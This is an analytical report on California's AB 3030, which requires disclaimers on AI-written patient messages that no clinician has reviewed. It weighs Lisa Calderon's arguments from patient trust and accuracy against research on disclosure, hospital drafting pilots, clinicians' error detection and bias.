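# Lisa Calderon's arguments for AB 3030 and for telling patients about AI

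## What AB 3030 requires and where Calderon argued for it

AB 3030 (Assembly Bill 3030) is a California law that requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to tell patients when generative artificial intelligence has written a message about their health and no licensed professional has reviewed it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 28 September 2024. It has been in force since 1 January 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care Services Bill (AB 3030)*, an entry in an online tracker of technology rules.

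Lisa Calderon, a Democrat from Whittier in Los Angeles County, wrote AB 3030. She represented the 56th district in the State Assembly, the lower house of California's Legislature. She did not sit on the Assembly's Health Committee, which gave the bill its first hearing. The Assembly Committee on Health's *Agenda* (2024) for 9 April lists a second Calderon bill, on adult day services under Medi-Cal, the state's health insurance for people on low incomes.

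In California's legislature, a bill's "author" is the legislator who introduces it, while its "sponsor" is often an outside group that asked for it. AB 3030 had no outside sponsor. The *Legislative Analysis* (2024) by the Medical Board of California, which licenses the state's doctors, lists the bill's author, Calderon, as its sponsor. The reasons on record under her name therefore appear to be her own and her office's, not a lobby group's. They are brief, and their core is a three-sentence written statement.

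### The technology

AB 3030 regulates generative AI, which is only one part of a much older and wider field. Legislative staff used Netflix and ChatGPT to explain the difference between predictive and generative AI in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 3030* (2024), a paper for the bill's second hearing. Netflix suggests shows using a predictive system that has learned from its customers' viewing habits. ChatGPT is a generative system that has learned from a huge body of text and produces new text. Generative systems can also make images, audio and video.

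A large language model is a generative system that produces text piece by piece, estimating at each step what should come next. Its answers are usually fluent whether or not they are true. A false statement stated as fact in its output is usually called a "hallucination."

Patients encounter these models mostly through the patient portal, a secure website or app, such as Epic's MyChart, where they look up test results and write to their clinicians. A hospital can connect a language model to the portal so that it drafts an answer to each incoming message, which a clinician then edits, sends or discards. The hospital can also let the software send messages that nobody has checked. AB 3030 treats these two arrangements very differently.

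### The law as enacted

The operative text is section 1339.75 of the Health and Safety Code, which fits on two printed pages. The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) places the duty on health facilities, clinics, solo doctors' offices and group practice offices. Health facilities include hospitals, nursing facilities and hospices, which admit people for a day or more, while clinics provide outpatient care.

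The list leaves out insurers and the companies that build the AI. A patient at home who asks ChatGPT about a rash gets no notice under AB 3030, because no clinic produced the answer.

The duty applies when one of these providers uses generative AI to produce a written or spoken communication about "patient clinical information", which means information relating to a patient's health status. Appointment scheduling, billing and other clerical matters do not count. A communication within the law's scope needs a disclaimer that generative AI produced it, and the place of the disclaimer depends on the medium:

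- In letters, emails and other occasional messages, it stands prominently at the beginning.
- In chat-based telehealth and other continuous online exchanges, it stays on display throughout.
- In audio, a voice gives it at the start and again at the end.
- In video, it stays on display throughout.

The Legislature did not prescribe wording for the AI disclaimer. The communication must also include clear instructions for contacting a human being, who can be a health care provider, an employee of the clinic or another "appropriate person." The law therefore does not guarantee that the patient can reach a clinician.

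AB 3030 requires neither the disclaimer nor the instructions if a licensed or certified human provider has read and reviewed the communication. The reviewer can be anyone with a licence or certificate under the part of the state's professional code that governs the healing arts, including nurses and pharmacists. The section defines eight terms but does not define "read and reviewed". It does not specify how closely the reviewer must read or require the clinic to keep a record of the reading.

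### Three messages to one patient

Suppose a blood test shows a patient's potassium slightly above normal. The clinic's language model writes a portal message that explains the result and advises a repeat test in two weeks.

If the software sends that message by itself, the law applies in full, because the message concerns the patient's health status and no licensed person has seen it. The message must open with the disclaimer and tell the patient how to reach a person at the clinic.

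If the patient's doctor reads and reviews the draft and sends it unchanged, the patient receives the same message, but the clinic doesn't have to include the disclaimer or the instructions. If a receptionist checked it instead, the clinic would still have to include both, because a receptionist holds no clinical licence.

Two weeks later the software sends a reminder with the time and place of the appointment. AI wrote it and nobody checked it, but the law doesn't require a disclaimer because scheduling is an administrative matter. If the reminder also explained that the patient's potassium had been high, it would probably count as clinical information. The section has no rule for messages that combine administrative and clinical information, so a cautious clinic would add the disclaimer.

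The patient has received three messages from an AI, and only one was marked. An unmarked message could be an AI draft that a professional read, something a person wrote from scratch, or a message about clerical business.

### From introduction to signature

Calderon introduced AB 3030 on 16 February 2024. A California bill must pass committees and a floor vote in each house, and if the second house amends it, the first must agree to the changes. The 27 June version of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024) lists three rounds of amendments in the Assembly and two in the Senate.

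The Assembly Health Committee heard the bill on 9 April. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee voted to pass an amended version on 23 April. The bill then went to the Appropriations Committee, which looks at costs. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *CA AB3030*, dates that referral to 29 April.

The full Assembly passed it on 20 May. FastDemocracy's *Health care services*, another tracking page, counts 71 votes in favour. Assembly members can get consent to add their votes after the clerk has closed the roll, and the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) for that day lists 15 who did so on AB 3030, all in favour. The 71 includes late voters such as Vince Fong, so the count announced in the chamber was presumably 56.

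In the Senate, the Health Committee heard the bill on 26 June and the Appropriations Committee on 5 August. The Senate passed it on 30 August, and the Assembly voted on the Senate's amendments the next day. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024) records Calderon on leave that day because of illness. Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, the majority leader, presented the bill in her place, and the Assembly agreed to the amendments by 75 votes to none, after Al Muratsuchi changed his vote from aye to not voting. The governor signed the bill four weeks later, and it became Chapter 848 of that year's statutes.

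### The author's statement

Before a committee hears a bill, its staff write an analysis for the members, which usually includes a few lines from the bill's author on why the bill is needed. Calderon's lines appear in almost identical words in the analyses for both April hearings. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Health paraphrased them under the heading "Purpose of this bill", while staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted them.

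Calderon began her written statement by noting that across California, "pilot programs are testing" generative AI as a tool to help clinicians communicate with patients. The statement names no hospital, though in committee she pointed to UC San Diego Health. The pilots make her case urgent, because patients may already be getting text that a machine wrote. But she was describing a tool that assists clinicians, and the enacted law requires no disclaimer when a clinician reads the draft before it goes out. That exemption did not exist when she made the statement, and the text before the privacy committee would have required a label even on messages that a human had reviewed.

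Calderon next appealed to trust. As AI spreads through the health system, she wrote, it is important "to maintain the trust between a patient and their provider". The word "maintain" implies that the trust exists and that undisclosed AI could erode it, but she did not explain how. Her conclusion also requires that a patient who reads the disclaimer will trust the clinic at least as much as one who never learns about the AI. She did not argue for this empirical claim, and it may be false.

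Her remaining reason, in the same sentence, was "ensuring the accuracy of information being communicated to patients". This is harder to connect to the bill, because a disclaimer does not change the message it accompanies. It can make medical information more accurate only by changing what people do. A patient might doubt a strange instruction and call the clinic, or a clinic might have a nurse read every draft to avoid the label. Calderon described neither possibility. The privacy committee's staff suggested the first, writing in their own voice that disclosure would let people "apply an appropriate degree of skepticism" to what they read. Calderon, however, spoke of trust, and a disclaimer that makes patients more skeptical may well make them less trusting.

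The statement ends by describing the bill, which requires a disclaimer and clear instructions for reaching a provider directly. It does not mention racial bias, the privacy of medical records or hallucination. The privacy committee's staff discuss all three prominently in their analysis, but as their own account of the risks rather than Calderon's. The health committee's staff attribute one further argument to her, a short defence of the early bill's lack of penalties.

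### What she said elsewhere

Legislators spent little time discussing AB 3030 aloud. CalMatters' *AB 3030*, the California news organisation's page tracking the bill, lists six discussions between 9 April and 31 August, totalling about eight minutes including other speakers. The Senate Appropriations Committee spent 41 seconds on it on 5 August. The Assembly spent about a minute on it on 20 May, which was normal for the day. In CalMatters' *Assembly Floor* (2024), the transcript of that session, Jim Wood warns members from the chair that they have nearly 500 bills to get through by the end of the week. The last floor discussion, on 31 August, also took about a minute. Calderon was ill, so she gave no closing speech.

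A web search found no press release from Calderon about the bill. Her known arguments for it all date from the spring and early summer of 2024. In a June 2025 article for California Black Media, Harvey (2025) listed AB 3030 among the state's measures on AI in health care and named Calderon as its author. The list also includes SB 503, a bill by Senator Akilah Weber Pierson that would make developers test health care AI for biased results. Calderon's statement did not address bias.

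The remaining sources are her two committee presentations, which follow nearly the same script. On 9 April, according to the CalMatters transcript, she repeated the sentence about pilot programs and cited UC San Diego as an example. She said that patients should know who they are communicating with and called AB 3030 "a good governance bill" for the ethical use of AI. She brought no witnesses. In closing, she told the committee that this was a new area of policy, "so important for all of our future", and promised to keep working on the text.

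An official of the Medical Board appeared with Calderon at the 26 June hearing. She now described the bill as requiring providers to disclose their use of AI only if no licensed professional had reviewed the message. In CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, her reasons were the same as in April, and both times she spoke of patients' confidence in the care they receive. Accuracy did not come up in either presentation, though the written statement gives it as much weight as trust.

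## The argument from patient trust

Calderon's spoken argument about trust was one sentence long. She told the Assembly Health Committee on 9 April 2024 that, as providers adopt generative AI, people should know who is on the other end of a message, "to ensure confidence in the healthcare that they're receiving". At the Senate hearing on 26 June, according to CalMatters' transcript, she replaced "ensure" with "maintain", the verb she had used about trust in her written statement. Nobody on either committee asked her how a disclaimer would ensure or maintain confidence.

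The Medical Board of California's analysis of the bill quotes a fact sheet from Calderon's office that gives more of her reasoning. Health care is personal, the office wrote, and patients can take months to develop trust in a provider. Generative AI may leave them struggling to understand "who they are communicating with and how their information is being used". The office concluded that providers must make sure the technology "doesn't deter patients from receiving the crucial care they need". The speeches don't mention the risk that patients may avoid care because they can't tell who they are communicating with. The bill doesn't address the concern about how clinics use patients' information, since the disclaimer doesn't tell patients where their data goes.

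Aaron Bone, the Medical Board of California's chief of legislation and public affairs, testified beside Calderon in June. Bone told the senators that the bill would help consumers make decisions about their care, and would foster trust by making clear whether patients are dealing with a human provider or software and how they can reach a person. The board's staff had recommended support in May on similar grounds, adding that the bill fitted new guidance from the Federation of State Medical Boards in favour of openness about AI. Neither Bone nor the staff cited evidence that disclosure raises trust. Bone's description also suits the earlier bill better than the law, because the review exemption means that an unmarked message may still have been drafted by AI.

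Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. Good care depends on trust.
2. Patients care whether a person wrote to them.
3. If a clinic used AI without telling patients and they found out, they would trust it less.
4. A disclaimer preserves the trust that silence would have put at risk.

Few people would dispute the first. The others are claims about how patients react, and researchers have tested versions of all three.

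Patients can trust a clinician, believing that the doctor is competent and on their side, or trust a message, believing what it says and being ready to act on it. Either kind of trust may be unwarranted. Someone who believes a false message, for example, trusts it but would be better off doubting it. Calderon's "confidence" could mean trust in the clinician, trust in the message, or warranted trust in either, and a disclaimer might strengthen one while weakening another.

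### Whether patients care who wrote

Patients say they want to be told about AI in their care. Platt, Nong and colleagues (2024), in *Public Attitudes Toward Notification of Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, surveyed 2,021 American adults from a national panel in the summer of 2023. Of these, 62.7% said it was "very true" that being notified about AI in their care was important to them, and only 4.8% said it was "not at all true". The average was 3.39 on a four-point scale, compared with 3.15 in an earlier survey that used the same scale to ask about notification of the use of people's health information. Being notified about AI therefore seems to matter to people at least as much as being notified about the use of their data. It mattered most to respondents over 60 and least to those under 30.

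The question covered AI in health care generally, not messages specifically, and respondents gave nothing up by calling a notice important. Patients make finer distinctions when they can discuss their views. In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, a small study, 28 participants (two thirds) wanted to be told about every use of AI in their care, but some in the focus groups didn't mind if appointment scheduling was left out. AB 3030 doesn't require a notice for scheduling messages either.

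So the second premise is fairly safe.

### What a label does to trust

The study closest to Calderon's case comes from Duke University's health system in North Carolina. In late 2023, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, surveyed 2,511 members of a patient advisory committee, of whom 1,455 responded. Each participant was asked to read three exchanges over three weeks, about a prescription refill, a drug's side effect and a possible cancer on a scan. A doctor wrote some of the replies, and GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, wrote the others, with minimal edits by physicians. Replies were labeled as written by a human, labeled as written by AI, or left unlabeled. The researchers varied the label independently of the real author, so some labels were false.

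Participants preferred the AI's text. On a five-point scale, they rated it 0.30 points higher than the doctors' for satisfaction and 0.43 higher for feeling cared for. Labeling a reply as AI-written lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with a human label (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.22) and by 0.09 compared with no label (0.01 to 0.17). Of the participants told that a computer had written the reply, 78% were satisfied, compared with 81% of those told nothing and 82% of those told that a human had written it.

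That penalty was small, and smaller than the advantage of the AI's text, so an AI reply with an honest label should still have scored about 0.2 points higher than a doctor's reply with no label. The seriousness of the topic made no detectable difference to the penalty. But Cavalier and colleagues measured satisfaction, usefulness and feeling cared for, none of which is quite trust. Their respondents were also older and better educated than the members who didn't answer, and were reacting to invented messages rather than news about their own health.

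Two experiments by a German team bear more directly on trust in the message. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed participants identical answers to questions on topics such as quitting smoking and acid reflux. They told one group that a physician had written the answers, another that an AI had, and a third that a physician and an AI had worked together. In the first experiment, with 1,050 participants, people who believed an AI had written the advice rated it less reliable, by 0.28 standard deviations, and less empathetic, by 0.27, which researchers usually call small effects. In the second, with 1,230 people representative of the British population, participants were also less willing to follow advice they thought involved AI, by at least 0.31 standard deviations.

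Ratings for the joint physician and AI label were as low as those for AI alone. AB 3030, as Calderon first presented it, would have let clinics label a checked message as written by AI and reviewed by a human, and a later draft required that label. The ratings suggest that patients would have rated such messages about as low as unchecked ones.

Trust in the clinician suffers too. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2025), 1,276 American adults looked at advertisements for fictitious family doctors, some of which said that the doctor used AI. Doctors whose advertisements didn't mention AI scored 3.88 out of 5 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.62 for those who used it for diagnosis and 3.66 for those who used it only for administration. Willingness to book an appointment fell from 3.61 to 3.16 with diagnostic AI. Advertisements differ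 from portal messages, and a doctor who boasts of using AI may put people off for other reasons. Still, the result is awkward for the fact sheet, because Calderon's office feared that AI would deter patients from seeking care, and in this study mentioning AI made people less willing to book an appointment.

Some evidence points the other way. *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency* reports two trust games played for real money, in which people mostly did not punish partners who disclosed writing their messages with AI. The players were not patients, but unlike people filling in a rating scale, they had money to lose. The penalty for disclosure may also shrink with familiarity. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, participants preferred the AI's advice in 27% of dilemmas at first and in 47% once its quality was evident. Hiding the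 source raised that only to 53.7%. Both medical experiments on messages used text from GPT-3.5, and patients' attitudes may well have changed since.

### What happens if patients find out

Most of these results, which seem to count against the fourth premise, come from comparing a disclosed AI with a doctor or with an AI whose use is never revealed. Calderon's argument depends on a different comparison, between patients who are told from the start and patients who learn later that a friendly message about their test result came from an AI.

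Schilke and Reimann's *The transparency dilemma* makes that comparison, though not in medicine. Across thirteen experiments on people such as professors, managers and financial analysts, those who disclosed their AI use were less trusted than those who did not. It made no difference whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, trust fell even when people softened the disclosure by adding that a human had reviewed the output. But it fell further when a third party exposed the AI use, which Schilke called "the worst possible outcome" for trust.

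So the third premise is probably true. Whether the fourth follows depends on how often patients would find out about undisclosed AI. Suppose exposure reduces trust in a clinic twice as much as disclosure does, and undetected AI doesn't reduce it. Disclosure then preserves more trust only if patients would otherwise discover the AI more than half the time. The experiments don't measure how often this would happen in hospitals, and the rate could be low. Cavalier and colleagues found no difference between a human label and no label, and they suggest that readers assume a human author unless told otherwise. But a single news story about a hospital's unmarked messages could reach thousands of its patients in a day, including many whose doctor had written all their messages.

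A better defence of the disclaimer is that some loss of trust may be right. In the German experiments a physician had checked every answer, so participants who trusted the AI-labelled versions less were doubting sound advice. AB 3030 puts its disclaimer on messages that no licensed person has read, so some doubt seems reasonable. *From AI labels to trust*, a 2026 study of AI-made videos, argues that transparency may "appropriately reduce confidence". How much doubt is appropriate depends on how often the messages are wrong. The disclaimer can't help a patient pick out the bad messages, though, because it is the same on correct and dangerous ones. Calderon did not make this defence, and instead promised that the disclaimer would give patients confidence.

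### The federal Blueprint and the problem of fatigue

Staff of the California Assembly Health Committee justified the bill differently, by comparing it with the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding set of five principles that the White House published in 2022. They found the bill "generally aligned" with two of them. Under the principle on notice, people should know when an automated system is in use and understand how and why it contributes to outcomes that affect them. Under the principle on human alternatives, they should be able to opt out where appropriate and reach a person who can quickly deal with problems. AB 3030's disclaimer corresponds to the first principle, and its instructions for contacting a human correspond to the second.

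AB 3030 matches the Blueprint less closely than that suggests. The disclaimer tells patients that AI was used but not how it reached its answer. Patients can contact a person but cannot opt out of AI messages, and the law sets no deadline for a reply. Staff were also judging the March version of the bill, which did not yet include the review exemption. The Blueprint asks for notice even when the automated system is "not the sole input" to an outcome, which Cavalier and colleagues take to suggest that clinics should disclose any involvement of AI. On that reading, the law Newsom signed is further from the Blueprint than the bill staff praised.

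The same staff raised a practical objection to Calderon's case. The Blueprint also asks that notices be useful, meaningful and suited to the level of risk. The staff pointed out that people have limited attention and may suffer "notification fatigue", in which they see a warning so often that they stop reading it. Patients might also react to the disclaimer in different ways. The staff thought the disclaimer might be useful and meaningful, but that this was "not self-evident".

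The experiments above can't show whether patients would tire of the disclaimer, because fatigue takes repeated exposure. Duke's participants saw at most three messages, while someone with a chronic illness might get dozens in a year. The later amendments weakened the objection, since a clinic no longer has to label scheduling notices or anything a clinician has reviewed. Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) quotes Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, and colleagues calling autonomous AI "rare" in health care. If that still holds, few patients will see the disclaimer often enough to tire of it.

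Duke's patients ranked five possible disclosures. The most popular, which a third ranked first, was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." That wording reassures patients that a doctor was involved. A California clinic could hardly use it on a message covered by AB 3030, because no doctor wrote the message and the law applies only when no licensed professional has reviewed it. "Automated tools" is also an evasive name for generative AI.

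### The right to know

One response to all these experiments is that patients have a right to know who is writing to them, so a clinic owes them the disclaimer whether or not it makes them happier. Cavalier and colleagues took this view of their own results. They argued that the source of medical information is relevant to a patient's care, and that clinicians already hold more power than patients, so hiding the source would make the imbalance worse. They concluded that some dissatisfaction should not stop health systems from disclosing, a conclusion made easier by how slight the dissatisfaction in their study was.

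Existing law only partly supports this right. Informed consent requires doctors to disclose what would be material to a reasonable patient deciding whether to accept a service. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, said in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025) that the doctrine "does not necessarily impose a duty" to disclose AI in most cases. Mello and colleagues think the surveys weaken that position. Stanford Health Policy reports that they cite polls in which 60% of American adults would be uncomfortable with a doctor relying on AI, which suggests that many would think differently about their care if they knew AI was involved.

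In the German experiments, people were less willing to follow advice once they believed that an AI had helped to write it. This counts against the claim that labels preserve trust, but it is also good evidence that authorship is material to patients. A larger effect on what patients do would further weaken Calderon's argument from confidence and strengthen the argument from patients' right to know.

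One objection is that patients would also react to many things doctors rarely mention, such as the software that reads an electrocardiogram. In *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 focus-group study, a bioinformatician asked whether surgeons should also seek permission for each type of suture. Physicians worried about overwhelming patients, while patient advocates and ethicists mostly wanted patients to be told about AI use, including in messages sent through portals. Mello and colleagues take a middle position. According to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*, they warn that disclosing every tool is impractical and could itself erode trust.

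People agree more about disclosure when machines deal with patients directly. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a 2026 review, says patients should generally be told when they are interacting with a chatbot or automated system. It adds that the European Union's AI Act has required this since August 2026, and that Italy requires disclosure whenever AI is used in a patient's care. An unreviewed AI portal message is similar to a chatbot's, so AB 3030 requires disclosure where the patient's right to know is least controversial. People disagree about AI drafts that a doctor skims and sends, and California doesn't require disclosure for those.

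Even if patients have a strong right to know about AI, telling them does not make the message acceptable. Spector-Bagdady and London (2025), in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, distinguish choices that belong to the patient, such as whether to talk to a mental health chatbot, from the basic safety of the tools a clinic uses. A patient's agreement can settle those choices, but it cannot excuse unsafe tools, because patients cannot assess or repair a faulty system. A clinic that has good reason to think its software gives unreliable advice should not send that advice, even with a disclaimer.

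## The argument from accuracy and bias, and the hospital pilots behind it

If a disclaimer can't excuse an unreliable message, it matters how reliable the messages are. Calderon gave legislators one example of the technology in use, a pilot at UC San Diego Health. According to CalMatters, she told both houses' health committees that it was "integrating GenAI into MyChart". She didn't explain how the pilot worked or what its results were.

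### The San Diego pilot

UC San Diego was among the first health systems to work with Epic on building generative AI into the medical record. Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) describe the pilot in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*. When a patient messages the doctor through the portal about a refill, a test result, paperwork or a general question, the language model GPT-4 drafts a reply, which appears in the doctor's inbox with the patient's message. On one day in January 2024 this took 55 seconds on average. If no draft arrives within four minutes, the doctor sees the message without one.

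The doctor then chooses between two buttons, "Start with Draft" and "Start Blank Reply". The first opens the AI's text for editing and adds a sign-off with the doctor's name. No reply reaches the patient until the doctor sends it.

By default, the reply also told the patient that part of it "was generated automatically and was reviewed and edited by" the named doctor. San Diego's patients were therefore getting a notice months before Calderon introduced her bill, on messages that the final law exempts. In one published example, the notice already appears at the bottom of the AI's draft, before any doctor had worked on it, so a doctor who sent the draft unchanged would have wrongly told the patient that it had been edited.

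Fifty-two family doctors and internists volunteered for the study in the summer of 2023. The researchers randomly assigned 25 to get drafts immediately and 27 to get them three weeks later, and used 70 colleagues who hadn't volunteered as a further comparison. Across 10,679 replies, doctors with access to drafts spent 21.8% longer reading before they began to reply (95% confidence interval 5.2% to 41.0%), presumably because they also had to read the draft. Their replies were 17.9% longer. They spent 5.9% less time writing, but the confidence interval ran from a 16.6% saving to a 6.2% increase, so the true effect could be zero. The team had designed the study to detect a 20% saving.

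These changes are small when measured in seconds. In the group that started first, the median reading time rose from 26 seconds to 31. Some doctors valued the drafts as a compassionate starting point, while others disliked the "overly nice" tone or found that they kept recommending appointments.

The study came out on 15 April 2024, six days after Calderon presented the bill to the Assembly Health Committee and ten weeks before she presented it to the Senate's. It gives her accuracy argument little support, because the researchers measured time, length and doctors' opinions but did not count errors. The sample drafts are more revealing. In one, the AI replied to a patient with elbow pain that an X-ray or physical therapy might be necessary, a suggestion Tai-Seale and colleagues considered outside the AI's scope. The doctor kept the draft's friendly first sentence and told the patient that,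 without an acute injury, an X-ray probably wouldn't show much.

Another patient, who was losing weight on a prescription drug, had mentioned that the pharmacy stocked a 1.75 mg dose. The draft, written in the doctor's voice, included an offer to prescribe it, along with a recommendation to make an appointment first. The doctor deleted the offer and raised concerns about the dose and its side effects. The draft also included a promise to review the patient's records, which the doctor had already done. Both drafts contained plausible sentences that would have committed a doctor to something the doctor hadn't decided.

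In March 2024, Garcia, Ma and colleagues reported on a similar pilot at Stanford in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*. A later study from a large health system in New York City, *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), followed 75 health workers from October 2023 to August 2024. They used 19.4% of the drafts. Better prompts raised the rate from 12% to 20%, with most of the increase coming from physicians. The software drafted an answer to every message, including the 80% that never got a reply, so it gave staff more to read.

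Low use limits the harm that bad drafts can do. It also suggests that clinicians found most of these early drafts a poor starting point.

### What the staff added

Calderon makes her accuracy argument in a single clause of her written statement. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made the detailed case, naming three risks of AI in health care: bias, "memory" and hallucination.

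The staff illustrated hallucination by imagining a medical assistant that tells an elderly patient to swallow thirty tablets of Tylenol. They said nothing like this had happened yet. They also called a product that writes to patients "hypothetical", although the same paper quotes Calderon on the pilot programs and she had named San Diego's two weeks earlier. The staff seem to have been picturing software that talks to patients by itself, which San Diego's software did not do.

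The staff used "memory" to mean data retention. They wrote that once a model has learned from a piece of data, the only foolproof way to remove it is to retrain the model from scratch, so the spread of generative AI in medicine "threatens to be a privacy nightmare." This is a real worry if a company trains its models on patients' records. But a model can also process a record to answer one message without being trained on it, and whether the company may keep the text for training depends largely on its contract with the clinic.

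Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, described such a contract at a May 2025 hearing recorded in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Health* (2025). Her pediatrician's office had asked her to sign away medical privacy protections so that the doctor could use an AI scribe, software that listens to a visit and drafts the notes. She had since learned that larger health systems appeared to have negotiated contracts that protect patients' data, while her smaller one had not.

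Calderon's own remarks don't mention bias. She twice called AB 3030 a bill for the ethical use of AI, which could include fairness, but she didn't say so.

### How often drafts are wrong

Calderon's concern for accuracy was reasonable. A 2025 review, *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI*, describes a test in which eye specialists graded GPT-4's answers to common patient questions, about 20 for each of nine subspecialties. Between 54% and 90% of the answers were appropriate as replies to patients' messages. Most of the others contained unsuitable recommendations or wrong or incomplete information.

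Other results are more favourable to AI. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. Raters often judged the AI's replies to be as informative and clear as clinicians' own, and sometimes better. Yet in the live pilots, clinicians had to edit nearly every draft before sending it. Both findings can be true because most of the studies used simulated or anonymised messages, and a very good general answer can still be wrong for a particular patient if it doesn't account for something the doctor knows.

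Both reviews rely heavily on GPT-4, which is now several generations old. In a study presented in July 2026, researchers at Dartmouth tested a wider range of models. According to *ai drafted patient portal messages increase physician editing time*, these were Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and three smaller models, Llama, Aloe and Qwen. The researchers analysed 146,000 messages between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors. The drafts frequently contained errors and unnecessary details, and often failed to ask relevant follow-up questions. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that doctors may spend longer editing a draft than they would writing their own reply.

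That finding is harsher than San Diego's, where doctors' writing time stayed about the same. Different measures may explain part of the difference. Shryock explains in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* that the Dartmouth tool measures how closely a draft matches what a physician would write. A correct answer that takes a different approach could score badly, so the results can't be read as an error rate.

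*Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* compared five public chatbots in April 2026 and found substantial differences between them, with Gemini the best overall for safety and accuracy. These chatbots were answering the public, not drafting messages for a doctor. But the result matters for AB 3030 because clinics can put the same disclaimer on their messages whether they use the best model or the worst.

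### Whether doctors catch the errors

In a drafting pilot, an error harms a patient only if the doctor misses it. Biro and colleagues used a simulation, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, to test how often doctors miss such errors. According to *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors from a hospital system in the Baltimore–Washington area handled 18 patient messages, each with an AI-generated draft. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the doctors missed about two thirds of them.

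The study was small, and its patients weren't real. A doctor might notice more when they know the patient, or less when they are answering the fortieth message of the day, particularly if the previous thirty-nine drafts were fine. Michelle Mello, the Stanford law professor, told the May 2025 hearing that because the tools "work really well most of the time", the tired person checking them comes to trust them, according to CalMatters. She added that AI scribes save Stanford's clinicians only 2 to 20 minutes a day, because they still want to edit the notes. Clinicians would save more time if they stopped editing, but they would then no longer be a meaningful check on the AI.

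Suppose that 30 out of every 1,000 drafts contain a serious error. If a clinic sends them all unchecked, 30 bad messages reach patients, each with a disclaimer. If doctors review them all and miss two thirds of the errors, as in the simulation, 20 bad messages still reach patients, and the law doesn't require a disclaimer on any of them. Review is worth having, but if AB 3030 improves accuracy by pushing clinics to review more messages, it would cut serious errors in those messages by only roughly a third, unless doctors read more carefully than those in the study.

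Human messages contain errors too. Daniel Yang, who oversees AI at Kaiser Permanente, a large health system, told the same hearing that after seeing 18 patients in an urgent care shift he can forget whose mucus was green and whose was yellow. He argued for comparing AI with fallible doctors rather than with perfection. His argument is fair, and it weakens the case for a special warning on AI messages where the AI makes no more mistakes than a rushed doctor. Neither the San Diego nor the New York pilot measured whether AI meets that condition.

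### Bias in a written reply

The staff's main medical example of bias was a 2007 calculator that estimated whether a woman who had previously had a cesarean section could safely give birth vaginally. A 2017 study found that it predicted lower chances of success for Black and Latino patients than for white women. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says that doctors therefore performed more cesareans on Black and Latino patients. The staff's other example was a 2020 test of speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 42 white and 73 Black speakers. All five systems showed substantial racial disparities.

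Neither kind of system writes messages. The calculator is predictive AI at most, so AB 3030 doesn't cover it. Speech recognition is closer to what the law covers, because the law includes spoken messages and an AI that answers a clinic's phone has to recognize the caller's words before it can give a useful reply.

If the model's written replies were biased, it might tell one patient with chest pain to go to the emergency room and another who described the same pain to book an appointment, because of a name, a dialect or a few spelling mistakes. The staff gave no example of this.

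Witnesses at the 2025 hearing gave more closely related examples, though theirs were about AI scribes. Brent Sugimoto, a family doctor, had chatted with a patient who has HIV about scratches he got from clearing up pine needles. The AI's record of the visit mentioned intravenous drug use. Sugimoto guessed that the software had connected "needles" with "HIV". The error was both a hallucination and a stereotype, and it could have stayed in the patient's medical record. Yang said Kaiser's tests had found that the scribe could miss a block of conversation when the speakers switched from English to Spanish, because it checked the language only once a minute.

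People don't treat every patient's message equally either. *Patient-physician messaging by race, ethnicity, insurance type, and preferred language*, which the journal JAMA Network Open published in 2025, found significant disparities in how responsive care teams were to portal messages from primary care patients in one health system. Slower replies at practices that treat underserved patients explained part of the gap. *Portal triage tracks prose style, not clinical need* (epocrates, 2026) reports that a message's greeting, length and punctuation correlated with whether it reached the intended clinician.

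A language model receives the same greeting and punctuation, and it might reproduce the habits of human staff or respond properly to a badly punctuated message. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI*, a 2026 tutorial on testing such tools, calls their true effect on equity uncertain. The staff were right to raise bias as a risk, but their examples don't establish that AI-written replies are biased or that they are worse than the replies people would write.

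A disclaimer would do very little about bias. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician and researcher at Berkeley, told the 2025 hearing about a widely used family of algorithms that was supposed to find patients who needed extra help but instead predicted who would cost the most money. Black, poor and rural patients often cost less because they get less care, so the algorithms passed over many who were seriously ill. According to CalMatters, Obermeyer said that the developer, hundreds of health systems, the doctors and the patients had all failed to notice. Such problems show up only in large sets of data.

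A patient also can't tell whether a reply is biased, because they see only one answer and don't know what someone else with the same symptoms would have received. A hospital could test for bias by giving the model thousands of messages that differ only in the patient's name or language. Some later bills would require this kind of testing.

### The skeptical patient

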